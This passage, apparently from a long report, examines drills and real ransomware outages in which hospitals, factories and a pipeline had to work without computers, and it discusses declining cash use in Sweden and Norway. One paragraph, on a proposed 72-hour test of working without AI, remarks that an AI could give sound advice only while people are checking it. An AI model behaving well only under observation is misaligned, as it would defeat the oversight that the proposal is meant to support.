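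More flexible rules could be an improvement. Operators of a small reactor that shuts itself down safely may not need the same practice as those at a large plant, and a minimum practice requirement designed for older control rooms could waste their time. If the NRC does lower the requirements, the annual operating test becomes more important, because it would be the main way to notice that operators were losing skills. Cuts in record-keeping need more care. The FAA had to answer to its auditors because it could not count the practice it had encouraged, and the NRC would be in the same position if plants stopped recording who did what at the controls.

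## Drills with the automated system switched off

The yearly tests for reactor operators show whether each operator can do the job. An organisation whose staff all pass such tests may still be unable to work without its automated systems, because nobody knows who may order the switch to manual work or because the paper forms have run out. It can find these problems only by rehearsing as a whole.

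A drill rehearses a degraded mode, a planned way of operating with part of the normal system missing, usually slower and at lower volume. When a railway signal fails, the signaller can authorise drivers to pass it slowly, ready to stop. Air traffic controllers who lose radar can keep aircraft apart using the positions that pilots report by radio, but they need much wider gaps, so fewer aircraft get through. A drill covers the switch to degraded mode, the work done in it and the return to normal. It tests whether the organisation can run in that mode, while individual practice preserves a person's skill. Because hospitals depend on electronic patient records that sometimes fail, they have described their drills in some detail.

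### Designing a drill

The organisers first decide what event starts the drill and who may order the switch. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a guide from the US government's health-technology office, advises hospitals to write down when staff should declare a downtime (a period without the electronic records) and who then takes charge on the clinical and technical sides. Without such a rule, staff may lose hours waiting for the system to recover. In *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity*, clinicians recalled switching to paper at night with no clear leader or protocol. They wanted hospitals to treat a cyberattack as a major incident, which would bring in extra staff and give people roles. Staff may also not know at first what has failed, as in the eight-hour outage at a London intensive care unit that Lalmahomed, West and colleagues describe in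 *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019).

The organisers also decide what stays available during a drill. Hospitals often assume that staff can still open a read-only copy of the records. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (2026) describes a Korean hospital's training scenario that removes the records and the ordering system but leaves the network running, so staff can prescribe through an emergency program based on internal messaging. The scenario is a reasonable rehearsal for a faulty software update, but an attack that disabled the network would also disable the emergency program.

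A hospital that switches off its electronic records may no longer have an older way of working to return to. Dean Sittig, one of the ONC guide's main authors, told Relias Media that hospitals had paid for electronic records partly by cutting the runners who carried medication orders to the pharmacy (*EHR failures can be dangerous without having a contingency plan*). At least a third of the nurses in Sittig's hospital had never worked without a computer system.

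Because work is slower with the system off, the plan has to specify which work to refuse. Suppose a laboratory normally does 900 tests a day and can do only 300 by hand. If doctors keep ordering at the usual rate, 1,800 tests will be waiting after three days. If the laboratory can do 990 a day once its system returns, clearing the backlog will take another 20 days.

A hospital's usual figures on delays and errors come from the system that is off during a drill, so the hospital has to plan for observers to record them by hand. BayCare, which has four outpatient surgery centres in Florida, scores its yearly unannounced drill on a one-page form of yes/no questions, according to *Patient Safety Tool* in Becker's ASC Review. Staff fill in the same form after a real failure, so BayCare can compare the two. However, yes/no answers reveal little about how slowly or how accurately people worked.

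A drill also needs a time limit, grounds for stopping early, and conditions for returning to normal. After an outage, ONC advises hospitals to enter paper notes into the records, match temporary patient numbers to permanent ones, and restart the links between computer systems in an orderly way, since data in transit can disappear without warning. Staff rehearse these steps only if the drill continues after the systems come back on.

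### Seventy-two hours in one afternoon

On 17 May 2022, Ulm University Hospital in Germany rehearsed the first 72 hours of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, which compressed the three days into three hours. The data centre, radiology department, pharmacy and clinical chemistry laboratory each worked through the outage, while the crisis team handled a stream of messages about problems elsewhere.

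Because switching off the hospital's network would have endangered patients, the regular shift treated patients as usual while a second shift worked alongside it on paper, acting as if its equipment were disconnected. Only one or two people in each area had helped plan the exercise, so most participants faced the problems unprepared.

Pfenninger and colleagues concluded that the hospital benefited more from preparing for the drill than from the drill itself. Over eight months of preparation, the organisers asked every department which of its processes depended on computers. At first, only 1 of the 60 units they assessed had a written plan for an outage, but by the end about nine in ten did. The hospital bought stand-alone laptops and external drives for moving scans, arranged for staff to carry documents on a fixed round, and agreed with a neighbouring hospital to sterilise each other's instruments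 in an outage.

The exercise still exposed faults that the planners had missed. Mobile reception was unreliable in parts of the buildings, and a planned video conference failed because too many of the emergency phones could not connect to the internet. The blood bank was best prepared because it still worked mainly on paper. Pfenninger and colleagues expected departments to manage, on average, only a quarter to a third of their normal work in a real outage.

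Afterwards, participants rated the exercise's usefulness at 85 out of 100 on average, but rated the hospital's preparations, including their own, at only 34. Praise for a drill is therefore poor evidence of readiness. HSCC's *Operation Vital Signs Recap* (2026), from the US health sector's coordinating council, reports that participants in the sector's large 2026 exercise found it valuable and engaging. The council was still analysing what they had learned about readiness.

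### Whether drills improve performance

Four Swiss hospital pharmacies provide some of the better measurements. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* reports that each took part in two full-scale exercises at least four months apart, based on a major road accident and a terrorist attack. Assessors scored what the staff did:

| Measure | First exercise | Second exercise |
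|---|---:|---:|
| Expected actions completed | 69% | 84% |
| Average quality of actions, out of 5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Time to assemble the crisis team | 23 minutes | 5 minutes |

After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote a disaster plan and the fourth improved the one it had. The gains are large, but all four pharmacies drilled, so there is no comparison group to show how much they would have improved without the drills. Staff may also have learned what assessors look for. The drills had the pharmacies handle a rush of casualties while their computers were working, which required fast coordination but did not require staff to do an automated task unaided.

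The evidence from real outages is weaker still. A speaker quoted by Becker's Hospital Review credited rehearsal with getting one hospital through a month-long outage without significant harm to patients. Hospitals that rehearse probably also have better managers and more staff, so one success doesn't show that rehearsal was the cause.

Simulated patients allow closer observation. Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation*, had a doctor treat four critically ill patients, played by mannequins and an actor, without records, scans or most laboratory results. The doctor managed all four. But the only participant was an intensive-care specialist who had already worked through a real ransomware attack, so the result doesn't show whether the simulation teaches anyone.

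A hospital group could get better evidence from drills it already runs. It could drill a randomly chosen half of its wards in one quarter, then surprise every ward with the same simulated outage and compare the two groups' errors and delays. The remaining wards could have their drill the following quarter.

### What an easy drill misses

People perform better in an announced drill than they would in a real failure. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage* describes an exercise that staff had more than four months to prepare for. They used the time to print phone numbers and copy patient records, which was worthwhile, but it meant the exercise did not show how they would cope without that preparation. Yale New Haven Health's *Epic downtime drills ensure units are ready* describes unannounced ward visits by disaster planners. It lists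 common faults, including backup computers that somebody had unplugged from the emergency power supply, moved without telling the IT department, or left without important parts. If the planners had announced the visits, staff could have corrected these faults just for the day.

Short drills at quiet times also make an organisation look better prepared than it is. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that turned off its information system for an upgrade from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning, after warning every department. The hospital had 1,936 inpatients, but staff issued only 22 prescriptions through the emergency system. Each took nearly 19 minutes on average to carry out, a delay that might be tolerable at night but disastrous on a weekday morning.

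Even a long drill is usually much shorter than a serious attack. John Riggi, an adviser to the American Hospital Association, told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that recovery from ransomware typically takes 30 days or longer. Ulm compressed three days into three hours, which lets managers practise decisions but leaves out staff fatigue, repeated shift handovers and a growing backlog.

More realistic drills interrupt the service. *Determining surgical surge capacity with a hybrid simulation exercise* describes a mass-casualty exercise for which a Swedish hospital divided its emergency department in two and sent ambulances to its other sites. Real patients had half of the department, and some presumably travelled further. Cutting off access to records on a busy ward could do more harm, since a doctor might miss an allergy. Organisers can limit the danger with a second shift, as at Ulm,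 or by keeping the system running out of the participants' sight, as the USS Essex did with GPS.

A warship's crew can choose a safer time and place than a hospital's staff can to drill without automated systems, such as open water in good weather. Lin (2015), in *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats*, recalls a Navy captain who had seen the results of a 1997 exercise that exposed weaknesses in military networks. The captain planned to drill a cruiser in an "electronically denied environment" after returning to sea. Lin does not report how the crew performed.

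Realistic drills are not always worth the disruption and risk. In a tabletop drill, people talk through an outage without stopping any work. Aspirus Health, a US hospital group, held five of these and found that many staff had never practised with paper records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *When systems go dark*. It also found it needed forms in duplicate and triplicate, because several departments had to act on the same order. An organisation that has never drilled should probably start this way and save the riskier exercises for faults that discussion cannot reveal.

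### How often to repeat drills, and at what cost

ONC recommends an unannounced drill at least once a year. Corewell Health, a hospital group in the US Midwest, rehearses part of its downtime process every quarter, before scheduled upgrades, as Bulson and Brower report in *Electronic health record downtime responses*.

These intervals are conventions, not based on any measured rate of forgetting. They also describe how often the organisation drills, which can differ greatly from how often any one person does. If a ward has four crews and holds one drill a year with whichever crew is on duty, each crew drills about once every four years, and many of its members will have left between drills.

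Changes to equipment are another reason to repeat a drill. Ulm's heating, ventilation and other building controls would have kept working in an attack because they ran separately from the main network, but the hospital planned to move them onto it. A drill held before such a change gives false reassurance after it.

Staff time is the main cost. The Johns Hopkins exercise involved 600 participants and 30 evaluators and controllers. If each gave one eight-hour day, that would be 5,040 hours, or nearly three years of one employee's work, not counting the months of preparation. Pfenninger and colleagues complain that German hospitals have to pay for such exercises themselves, without federal or state funding. A tabletop drill for ten managers might take 30 staff hours in total, and an unannounced visit to a ward less.

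### A 72-hour test for work delegated to AI

A proposal posted to an online forum in 2026 would apply these methods to AI. Institutions would have to prove that they can operate without AI for 72 hours, within agreed limits on error, instead of stating in a policy that people remain in control.

The proposal applies this to a petrochemical plant where AI chooses settings and sorts alarms. The plant would list in advance the events that require staff to switch the AI off or restrict it to giving advice. These would include corrupted sensor data, pressure close to the limit for an emergency shutdown, and an operator's judgement that the AI's recommendations do not fit what the plant is doing. Console operators could order either change themselves. Shift supervisors would decide how long to keep the AI off, and security staff would investigate but could not veto urgent safety decisions.

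The plant would also set a target time for reaching safe manual control, such as having the unit stable within 30 minutes, and time operators against it in drills. After an incident, engineers would find the cause and check the AI's data and model. They would then bring the AI back in an advisory role, while operators continued to run the unit by hand and compared the AI's advice with their own decisions.

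The proposal illustrates the test with a hypothetical example in which plant operators expect to stabilise a distillation column within half an hour but find that they may need much longer. One of them has never run the column without the AI. The example suggests what to look for, but it is not evidence of how real plants would perform.

A full 72-hour run would test much that shorter drills leave out. It spans six 12-hour shifts, enough for a plant with four crews to test all of them. But the length is arbitrary. It is too short to show that people could sustain a reversal for months, and it may be needlessly long for a plant that can shut down safely and cheaply, where rehearsing the shutdown could be enough. The advisory stage is good at catching ordinary errors, but it is less reassuring if people doubt the AI's aims, because a system could give sound advice for as long as people were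 checking it.

### Working without AI for a day

Published accounts of organisations switching off AI in live operations to test their readiness appear to be rare. In *AI Play/Pause Days*, the software company Atlassian describes an experiment of its own that came fairly close. About 120 people used AI as much as possible for one day and avoided it for another. On the day without it, over 80 percent felt the urge to ask AI for help, and nearly a quarter turned to it without thinking.

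The experiment was meant to teach teams when AI is useful, so it was lenient. Participants knew the date, and Atlassian's instructions permit AI wherever avoiding it would block necessary work. Those exceptions are the most important tasks to identify in a readiness drill. A company could adapt the exercise by holding it without warning, recording every exception, and comparing the quantity and quality of the work with a normal day's.

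Software engineers can also practise on a simulated service, which puts no customers at risk. *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) describes a simulator in which an engineer leads the response to an online shop's outage while AI programs play the chief executive and other colleagues demanding updates. Kalache works for a company that helped to build the simulator and gives no results. Kalache also predicts that as AI takes over routine faults, the average repair time will fall but the hardest faults will take longer to fix, because engineers will have had less practice. Any company could check this prediction, but one that tracks only the average would mistake the change for an improvement.

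## Forced returns to manual work after cyberattacks and IT outages

Real outages are the nearest thing to an experiment on reversing delegation, because the organisation doesn't choose when they happen and has to manage with the skills its staff already have. Unlike a drill, an outage has no planned end, so staff who expect to use paper for an afternoon may still be using it a month later.

Four ransomware attacks between 2019 and 2021 are unusually well documented. The victims kept some work going, mostly by doing less and assigning more people to it, and three of them relied on people who had learned years earlier to work without computers. In all four cases, staff also switched off undamaged systems because they could not yet tell which were safe. An organisation that began to doubt its AI might also have to switch off systems before it knew which were safe.

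### Norsk Hydro's factories

Around midnight on 19 March 2019, ransomware began locking files on computers at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. According to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, a worker at an operations centre in Hungary recognised the attack two hours later and followed a scripted procedure to take the whole network offline, including email and payroll. By then the attack had disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs.

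Much of the machinery could still run. Hydro had kept its factories separate from its office computers, which helped it sustain production, according to *Ransomware taught key lessons*, a feature from Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. But the staff had lost a great deal of information. They took reference manuals out of filing cabinets, made do with faxes, Post-it notes and old PCs, and called in retired employees. It is unclear how many retirees came or how much they contributed.

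Four of Hydro's five business areas kept production close to normal by using what the company calls work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, had temporary stoppages at several plants. This is probably because it makes aluminium parts to order for more than 30,000 customers, so its workers need the details of each order, whereas a smelter can keep making the same metal for days without instructions.

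In Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*, the head of Extruded Solutions said workarounds had brought the division very close to normal output. Awen Collective's *Cyber Attack on Norsk Hydro* (2019) reported that, more than two weeks after the attack, some parts of the company were still working manually and were only 85 percent as effective as usual. Neither claim is a careful measurement, since the first comes from an executive who had reason to reassure customers and the second from a security firm's blog.

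### Twenty-eight days on paper in Vermont

On the morning of 28 October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center lost its phones and then its internet connection. Its electronic patient records were undamaged, but the hospital took them offline to protect them from the malware, according to its president's *Written testimony* (Leffler, 2023) to Congress. Staff worked without the records for 28 days. During that first month, technicians worked around the clock to wipe and rebuild more than 1,300 servers. They also wiped over 5,000 computers, and the last of the hospital's roughly 600 applications returned in early January.

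Many of the younger doctors had never written an order on paper. Leffler testified in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Combating Ransomware Attacks* (2023) that the hospital had to teach them, and experienced doctors and nurses did the teaching while they treated patients. The lessons could be short because the young doctors had delegated only the paperwork to the computer and already knew what to order.

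Coordination took more effort. On the second day the hospital set up one team to restore the computers and another to run care on paper. Senior clinicians from surgery, emergency medicine, obstetrics and other departments met up to twice a day to decide which treatment they could give safely, which could wait, and which patients to send to hospitals in other states. Staff whose work the clinicians had postponed then double-checked the paper system.

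The hospital also lacked information that clinical skill could not replace. It had saved only three days of upcoming appointments, so by Monday morning clinic staff did not know who was coming, when or why. Leffler went on the news to ask patients to bring whatever medical information they had. Laboratory results came out on paper, in a pile that grew about six inches thick. Administrators carried urgent results to the wards on foot, and medical students filed the rest.

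During the month, the hospital delivered hundreds of babies and carried out heart, trauma and cancer surgery. Ring and Renault (2020) reported in *Hospitals fighting COVID face another challenge* that it cancelled non-urgent appointments. Leffler testified that the dialysis and chemotherapy units stayed open with extra staff. The Verge (2021) reported that hospitals in the network delayed some chemotherapy and mammogram appointments, which could have happened even with the units open.

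Leffler also said the care was safe and high-quality, but gave no figures on errors or deaths, and a hospital's president is not a neutral judge of its care. The attack's $65 million cost to the hospital is more certain. Leffler, an emergency doctor for 30 years, called the attack much harder than the pandemic.

### Ireland's health service

In May 2021, an attack hit Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, and the HSE switched off all its IT systems. Vermont's doctors had been able to send some patients to hospitals that still had computers, but Irish doctors had fewer such options. Staff lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones at once, and switched to pen and paper, mobile phones, fax machines and meetings in person, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's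 board. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy.

The attackers released the decryption key after six days, although the government had refused to pay. After a month, the HSE had still restored only about half of its applications. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) puts the time to restore service at 130 days, compared with an average of 70 for such incidents. PwC thought it highly likely that without the key, recovery would have taken considerably longer and some data would have been permanently lost. How long Irish hospitals had to work by hand therefore depended partly on the attackers' decision to release the key.

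PwC found that the HSE had no list of its clinical systems ranked by importance, so the recovery teams could not at first concentrate on the most urgent ones. A week into the outage, doctors, nurses and midwives received clinical indemnity, presumably because they were treating patients without their usual information. An organisation could prepare such a list and arrange the legal cover in advance, at little cost.

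PwC judged that the parts of the health service that still used paper records were "arguably best-equipped" to keep treating patients through a long outage. It was right to hedge, because it looked at only a sample of hospitals and published no comparison of how much work paper-based and computerised services managed. Its judgement fits the German exercise at Ulm, where the blood bank was best prepared for the same reason. But the paper-based departments had never delegated the work, so they are not examples of preserving a skill after delegation. PwC took their dependence on paper as a sign of how badly the health service needed modernising.

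Going back to the computers created more work. In December 2021, more than two months after the last servers came back, PwC advised the HSE to continue reconciling the medical data that staff had recorded by other means during the outage.

### Why Colonial Pipeline did not run by hand

A week before the Irish attack, ransomware locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. A control-room supervisor shut the pipeline down. Investigators later found no evidence that the attackers had reached the systems that control the flow of fuel. But the chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that even a 1 percent chance that they had would have justified the shutdown (*Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

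The pipeline was down from Friday to the following Wednesday. Drivers bought petrol in a panic, and nearly 16,000 filling stations ran dry. Employees kept the fuel in the pipe under pressure, reading gauges by hand along the route, so that the company could restart quickly.

A senator asked whether Colonial could run the pipeline manually. Blount replied that it had run small portions by hand to relieve shortages. The operations team had considered running the whole pipeline that way but concluded that repairing the computers would be quicker. Blount added that many of the people who once ran American pipelines by hand "are retiring or they are gone", and that Colonial was fortunate to have the last of that generation.

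Blount testified that the pipeline stood idle because manual operation would have taken too long to set up. A 5,500-mile pipeline would need crews at many sites, however well they remembered the work. A shortage of experienced people may have contributed to the delay, but Blount did not say so, and his testimony does not establish that people had lost the skill to run the pipeline.

The team's decision also depended on how soon it expected the repair. If manual operation takes ten days to set up, the effort is wasted if the computers are back in five days, but well worth making if they are down for three months. A company that has abandoned a system because it no longer trusts it has no repair to wait for.

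Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, Joseph Blount, agreed to pay a ransom of $4.4 million, and the company paid it the day after the attack, before it knew how much of its network was affected. Norsk Hydro, which could keep most of its production going, did not pay. Being able to work without its systems seems to have given Hydro bargaining power. But Ireland also refused to pay, though it was far less able to cope, so the decision clearly depends on other things too.

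### Deaths in hospitals under attack

Testimony from executives reveals little about harm to patients, but the health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay measured it in *Hacked to Pieces*. They linked 74 ransomware attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

The researchers started with patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, since no hospital could have selected them in response to it. They compared these patients with others who had left the same hospitals in the previous five weeks. Because people still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, the researchers made the same comparison at unattacked hospitals elsewhere in the state and subtracted that difference from the one at the attacked hospitals. They left out the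 attacked hospitals' neighbours, which may have been taking in diverted patients.

Among patients who were in hospital when the attack began, the in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about one extra death per 130 patients. This was a 20.7 percent increase, which implies a usual rate of about 3.7 percent. The estimate is uncertain, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time if attacks had no effect. The increase was 36 percent when the researchers used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison.

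The study appeared in a journal as *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives an increase of 34 to 38 percent. The working paper has more detail on who was affected:

| Patients | Rise in deaths in hospital |
|---|---:|
| In hospital when the attack began | 21–36% |
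| The same, in the 31 most disruptive attacks | 36–55% |
| The same, Black patients only | 62–73% |
| Admitted during the first week of the attack | 13–15% |

The last figure is harder to interpret than the others because hospitals under attack turn some patients away, and those they admit may have a higher or lower risk of dying than usual.

McGlave and colleagues found a rise in deaths in hospital but no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. The definition of the 30-day measure suggests that it also counts patients who died before they could leave. If it does, some of the extra hospital deaths may have been of patients who would otherwise have died soon afterwards at home or in a hospice. The rise in hospital deaths is therefore good evidence of harm to very sick patients, but weaker evidence of how many people lost months or years of life.

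Hospitals also treated 17 to 25 percent fewer Medicare patients in the first week, depending on the department, but numbers recovered within two or three weeks. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack*, which uses the same database of attacks, found that admissions fell by 14.7 percent at rural hospitals and 16.9 percent at urban ones.

McGlave and colleagues detected no matching fall in the number of clinicians at work, so each clinician probably had fewer patients than usual. Deaths still rose, which means the extra time per patient evidently didn't make up for what the staff had lost. Imaging was probably a large part of that loss, since outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44 percent, more than revenue from any other service.

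For this reason, the study can't show how many deaths, if any, resulted from lost skill. Even a doctor who remembers paper charts perfectly can't read a scan that won't load. Researchers could look for the effect of skill by comparing hospitals that had used electronic records for many years before an attack with hospitals that had adopted them recently. If forgetting matters, deaths should rise more in the first group. The comparison would have to account for other differences between the groups, because late adopters may also be smaller or poorer.

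### Who coped, and why

Other victims fared worse than Hydro, or at least said less about how they coped. McGlave and colleagues quote news reports of two attacks on American hospital chains. The British cases come from the BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told*. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* and Slaughter and May's *Same Warnings. Same Threats. Bigger Consequences* (2025) give cost estimates for two of them.

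| Victim | What happened to the work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Universal Health Services, US hospitals, 2020 | Staff used paper for everything and could not see patient histories, X-rays or CT scans | – |
| CommonSpirit Health, US hospitals, 2022 | Emergency nurses at one hospital reportedly called 911 because they could not care for all their patients | – |
| Marks and Spencer and the Co-op, British retailers, 2025 | Shelves went empty | Over £300 million (Marks and Spencer) |
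| Jaguar Land Rover, British carmaker, 2025 | Production lines stopped | £1.9 billion |

The cases differ most clearly in how much the work depended on information held only in the system that went down. Hydro's smelters needed little of this information, but its made-to-order plants needed a lot. Irish departments with paper files still had their patients' histories, while Vermont's clinics did not know which patients were due on Monday. A car factory that must get parts to the right vehicles in the right order may have no useful way to operate manually, however skilled its workers are.

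Experienced staff helped in Vermont, at Hydro and at Colonial, but none of the three organisations is known to have kept them as a precaution. They happened to be still working, or were retired and willing to return. Bainbridge's worry about plants that relied on former manual operators applies to hospitals too. By the 2040s most of the doctors who trained on paper will have retired, and a hospital facing an outage like Vermont's may have nobody to teach its staff to work on paper unless it has practised in the meantime.

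Extra workers also mattered, though many of them did not know the manual job. Vermont's administrators and medical students could carry and file results without being able to interpret them, and National Guard soldiers helped reset computers. A plan for manual work can therefore divide the tasks so that people with scarce skills don't spend their time carrying results between floors.

All the organisations had to do less work, but some were better at choosing what to cut. In Vermont, senior clinicians made that choice every day. In the US hospitals that McGlave and colleagues studied, the fall in admissions came entirely from unplanned ones, and 26 percent fewer patients arrived by ambulance. The hospitals may have cut emergency work rather than planned admissions because diverting an ambulance is quicker than rearranging an operation. Whether cutting emergency work was safer depends on how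 far away the next hospital was.

These comparisons are limited because the attacks differed in severity and organisations that managed well have more reason to describe how they did so. Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* describes how Hydro held daily press conferences and let journalists into its control rooms. Companies that handled an attack badly are seldom so open, which probably makes manual work look more successful than it usually is.

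### Official advice to plan on paper

In October 2025, after the attacks on retailers and Jaguar Land Rover, the British government wrote to chief executives strongly recommending that they keep physical copies of their plans for responding to a cyberattack. The BBC reported that the National Cyber Security Centre suggested storing the plans on paper or offline and including how teams would communicate without work email.

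Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said every organisation should prepare to work without its IT (Griffin, 2025, *Prepare to work without IT at all, warns UK cyber chief*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Senior Execs Falling Short on Cyber-Attack Preparedness, NCSC Warns* (2025) quotes him telling leaders that they must know how to keep going if an attack gets through.

A printed plan is cheap and would have helped in the first hours of several of these attacks. Vermont's managers had to buy a shop's entire stock of walkie-talkies, and the HSE had to work out which systems to restore first. But a young doctor can't learn to write a paper order from a plan, and plans go out of date. A clinic can't use a plan printed in March to find out which patients are coming on a Monday in November. It also needs a list of appointments that is updated daily and stored where an attack on the network can't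 reach it, and the list needs to cover more than the next three days.

Horne's advice to keep operating is harder to follow in some industries than in others. A hospital has to continue, but a carmaker might reasonably decide never to build cars by hand and to spend the money on stopping safely and rebuilding its systems quickly, which Horne also recommends. The carmaker should then state this in its plan, so that nobody counts on a manual fallback that doesn't exist.

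### What the outages imply for AI

In one respect, these outages make reversing delegation to AI look easier than it would be, because people mostly lost their tools while still in daily practice at the central task. Vermont's doctors had been diagnosing and prescribing up to the morning of the attack. If an AI system had been choosing the treatments for ten years, an hour's lesson in filling out paper forms would not have been enough.

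In another respect, these incidents make reversing delegation to AI look harder. Ransomware took away phones, email, scans and records all at once. A hospital that withdrew only its diagnostic AI would still have all of these, and if its doubts about the AI had grown slowly, it could return the work to people one department at a time. Much of the harm that McGlave and colleagues measured may come from losses that such a hospital would avoid. This holds only if the hospital can remove the AI without disabling other systems. If AI agents also run the records and scheduling, switching them off could be much like a ransomware attack.

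Everyone in these cases also expected the computers to come back, so they postponed appointments, worked exhausting hours and let paper pile up to be entered later. People can do that for a month, but in a reversal lasting a year, the postponed patients still need treatment and the exhausted staff start to resign. The organisation then has to hire and train people or accept permanently lower output. None of the four organisations had to do either, so it is unknown whether they could have.

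Outside help may also be scarcer if many hospitals use the same AI model and lose trust in it on the same day, because they would all be short of capacity at once. McGlave and colleagues found that neighbouring hospitals absorbed nearly all of the emergency patients whom attacked hospitals could not treat, with no detectable rise in deaths among their own patients. The neighbours could do this because their computers were running. Ireland in 2021 is the closest of these cases to a simultaneous failure, and more than half of its acute hospitals cancelled services.

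Finally, people took back only tasks that humans had done competently within living memory, often in the same building. The outages therefore provide no evidence about work that AI does better than any human expert, or work that nobody has ever done without AI.

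## Cash, paper ballots and other non-digital fallbacks

In Ireland's health service and at Ulm's hospital, the departments best prepared to work without computers were those that had never stopped using paper. Some countries deliberately keep older methods in use. Shops still take banknotes in places where nearly everyone pays by card, and most American voters cast a paper ballot even though a machine will count it. Each of these is a parallel system, a complete older method that people keep running alongside the digital one.

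A parallel system such as cash needs much more than individual skill. Nearly every adult can count out change, but cash also requires printed notes, stocked tills, security vans, a bank that accepts the day's takings, a legal right to pay with it, and customers who carry it. Some of these parts need a minimum amount of use. A security van, for example, costs almost as much to run half empty as full.

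### How cash reaches a till

Cash in Sweden is an example of a fallback that few people use. In a survey for the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026), 5 percent of respondents had paid cash for their last purchase in a shop, compared with 10 percent in 2023 and 40 percent fifteen years earlier.

The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, issues the notes. Security companies carry them to cash machines and shops, the public spends them, and shops deposit them at banks. Private companies do most of this work, and only two of them, Bankomat and Loomis, have agreements to collect notes from the Riksbank.

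For several years, Loomis was the only company moving cash around the country. In mid-2025 Bankomat, a bank-owned cash machine operator, began transporting its own cash instead of paying Loomis. Although there were still notes to deliver and customers to withdraw them, transport problems put up to 30 percent of its machines out of service at times between May and September.

The banks nevertheless met their legal duty to ensure that 99.7 percent of the population lives within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw cash. They could count ICA supermarkets, which made up 41 percent of all withdrawal points by December 2025. Only customers of two banks can withdraw money there, and only if the till holds enough. The Riksbank also reports a calculation that banks could remove 838 cash machines from the three largest cities and still comply. The rule measures distance, so compliance shows little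 about how many people could get cash in a crisis.

### Why falling use raises the cost

The Riksbank's *Cost of payments in Sweden* (2023) estimates what payments cost society, including people's time. In 2021 a cash payment cost 13.4 kronor and a card payment 4.4 (1,000 kronor is about €93). After inflation, the cost of paying a business in cash had almost tripled since 2002. Part of the reason is that vaults, vans and cash machines are hard to scale down as use falls:

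cost per payment = fixed costs ÷ number of payments + handling cost of each payment

Swedes made about 315 million cash payments in 2021. If the fixed costs were 2 billion kronor a year and handling cost 7 kronor a payment (an invented split), each payment would cost about 13.3 kronor. Each would cost 19.7 kronor if people made half as many payments, and 32.4 kronor if they made a quarter as many.

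Rising costs can lead shops to stop taking cash, which lowers its use further. A retail representative quoted in Central Banking's *Merchants in the cash system* said shops will keep taking cash if the cost is reasonable and more than a very small share of customers want to use it. Bank of Finland's *Significant differences across industries and regions in the costs of processing cash*, based on 208 retailers, found that retailers paid outside firms an average of €1,293 for cash services in 2024. The average was €1,727 in eastern Finland, where distances are probably longer. Remote villages may therefore lose their cash services first, although they may also have the fewest alternatives when the network fails.

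Shops stop accepting cash for reasons besides cost. About a third of the small Swedish businesses the Riksbank surveyed do not accept cash. Those that had stopped accepting it most often mentioned the risk of robbery and other security problems, followed by the time cash takes and the difficulty of depositing it.

Nobody has established the level of use below which a cash system collapses. Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, reports in *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026) that cash has held steady at around 3 percent of payments in shops since 2020. Cash use in Australia has stabilised at a much higher level, about 15 percent in 2025, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Cash Use in Australia* (2026). So a decline can stop well short of zero. But Norwegian law supports cash, each cash payment there cost even more than in Sweden, and Norges Bank still considers cash services vulnerable.

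### Laws and household reserves

Although Swedish banknotes have long been legal tender, the Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?* explains that freedom of contract generally let shops refuse them. Since 1 July 2026, a new law has required food shops and pharmacies with staffed checkouts to accept cash, with some exceptions, according to the Riksdag's summary, *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. The law also requires banks to provide places for consumers to deposit cash, and requires services that supply shops with change and take in their earnings. Without these services, a shop could have to accept cash that it had no practical way to deposit. The Riksbank wanted staffed petrol stations to have to accept cash too, since fuel matters in a crisis.

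Norway strengthened consumers' right to pay cash in 2024. The rule, quoted in Norges Bank's *The right to pay cash*, covers premises where a business regularly sells to consumers. Norwegian banks must also offer adequate cash services, and they provide a large part of these at the tills of about 1,450 grocery shops. The grocery shop service stops working when the shops' card terminals switch to their offline backup, so people lose a major source of cash just when they are most likely to want it.

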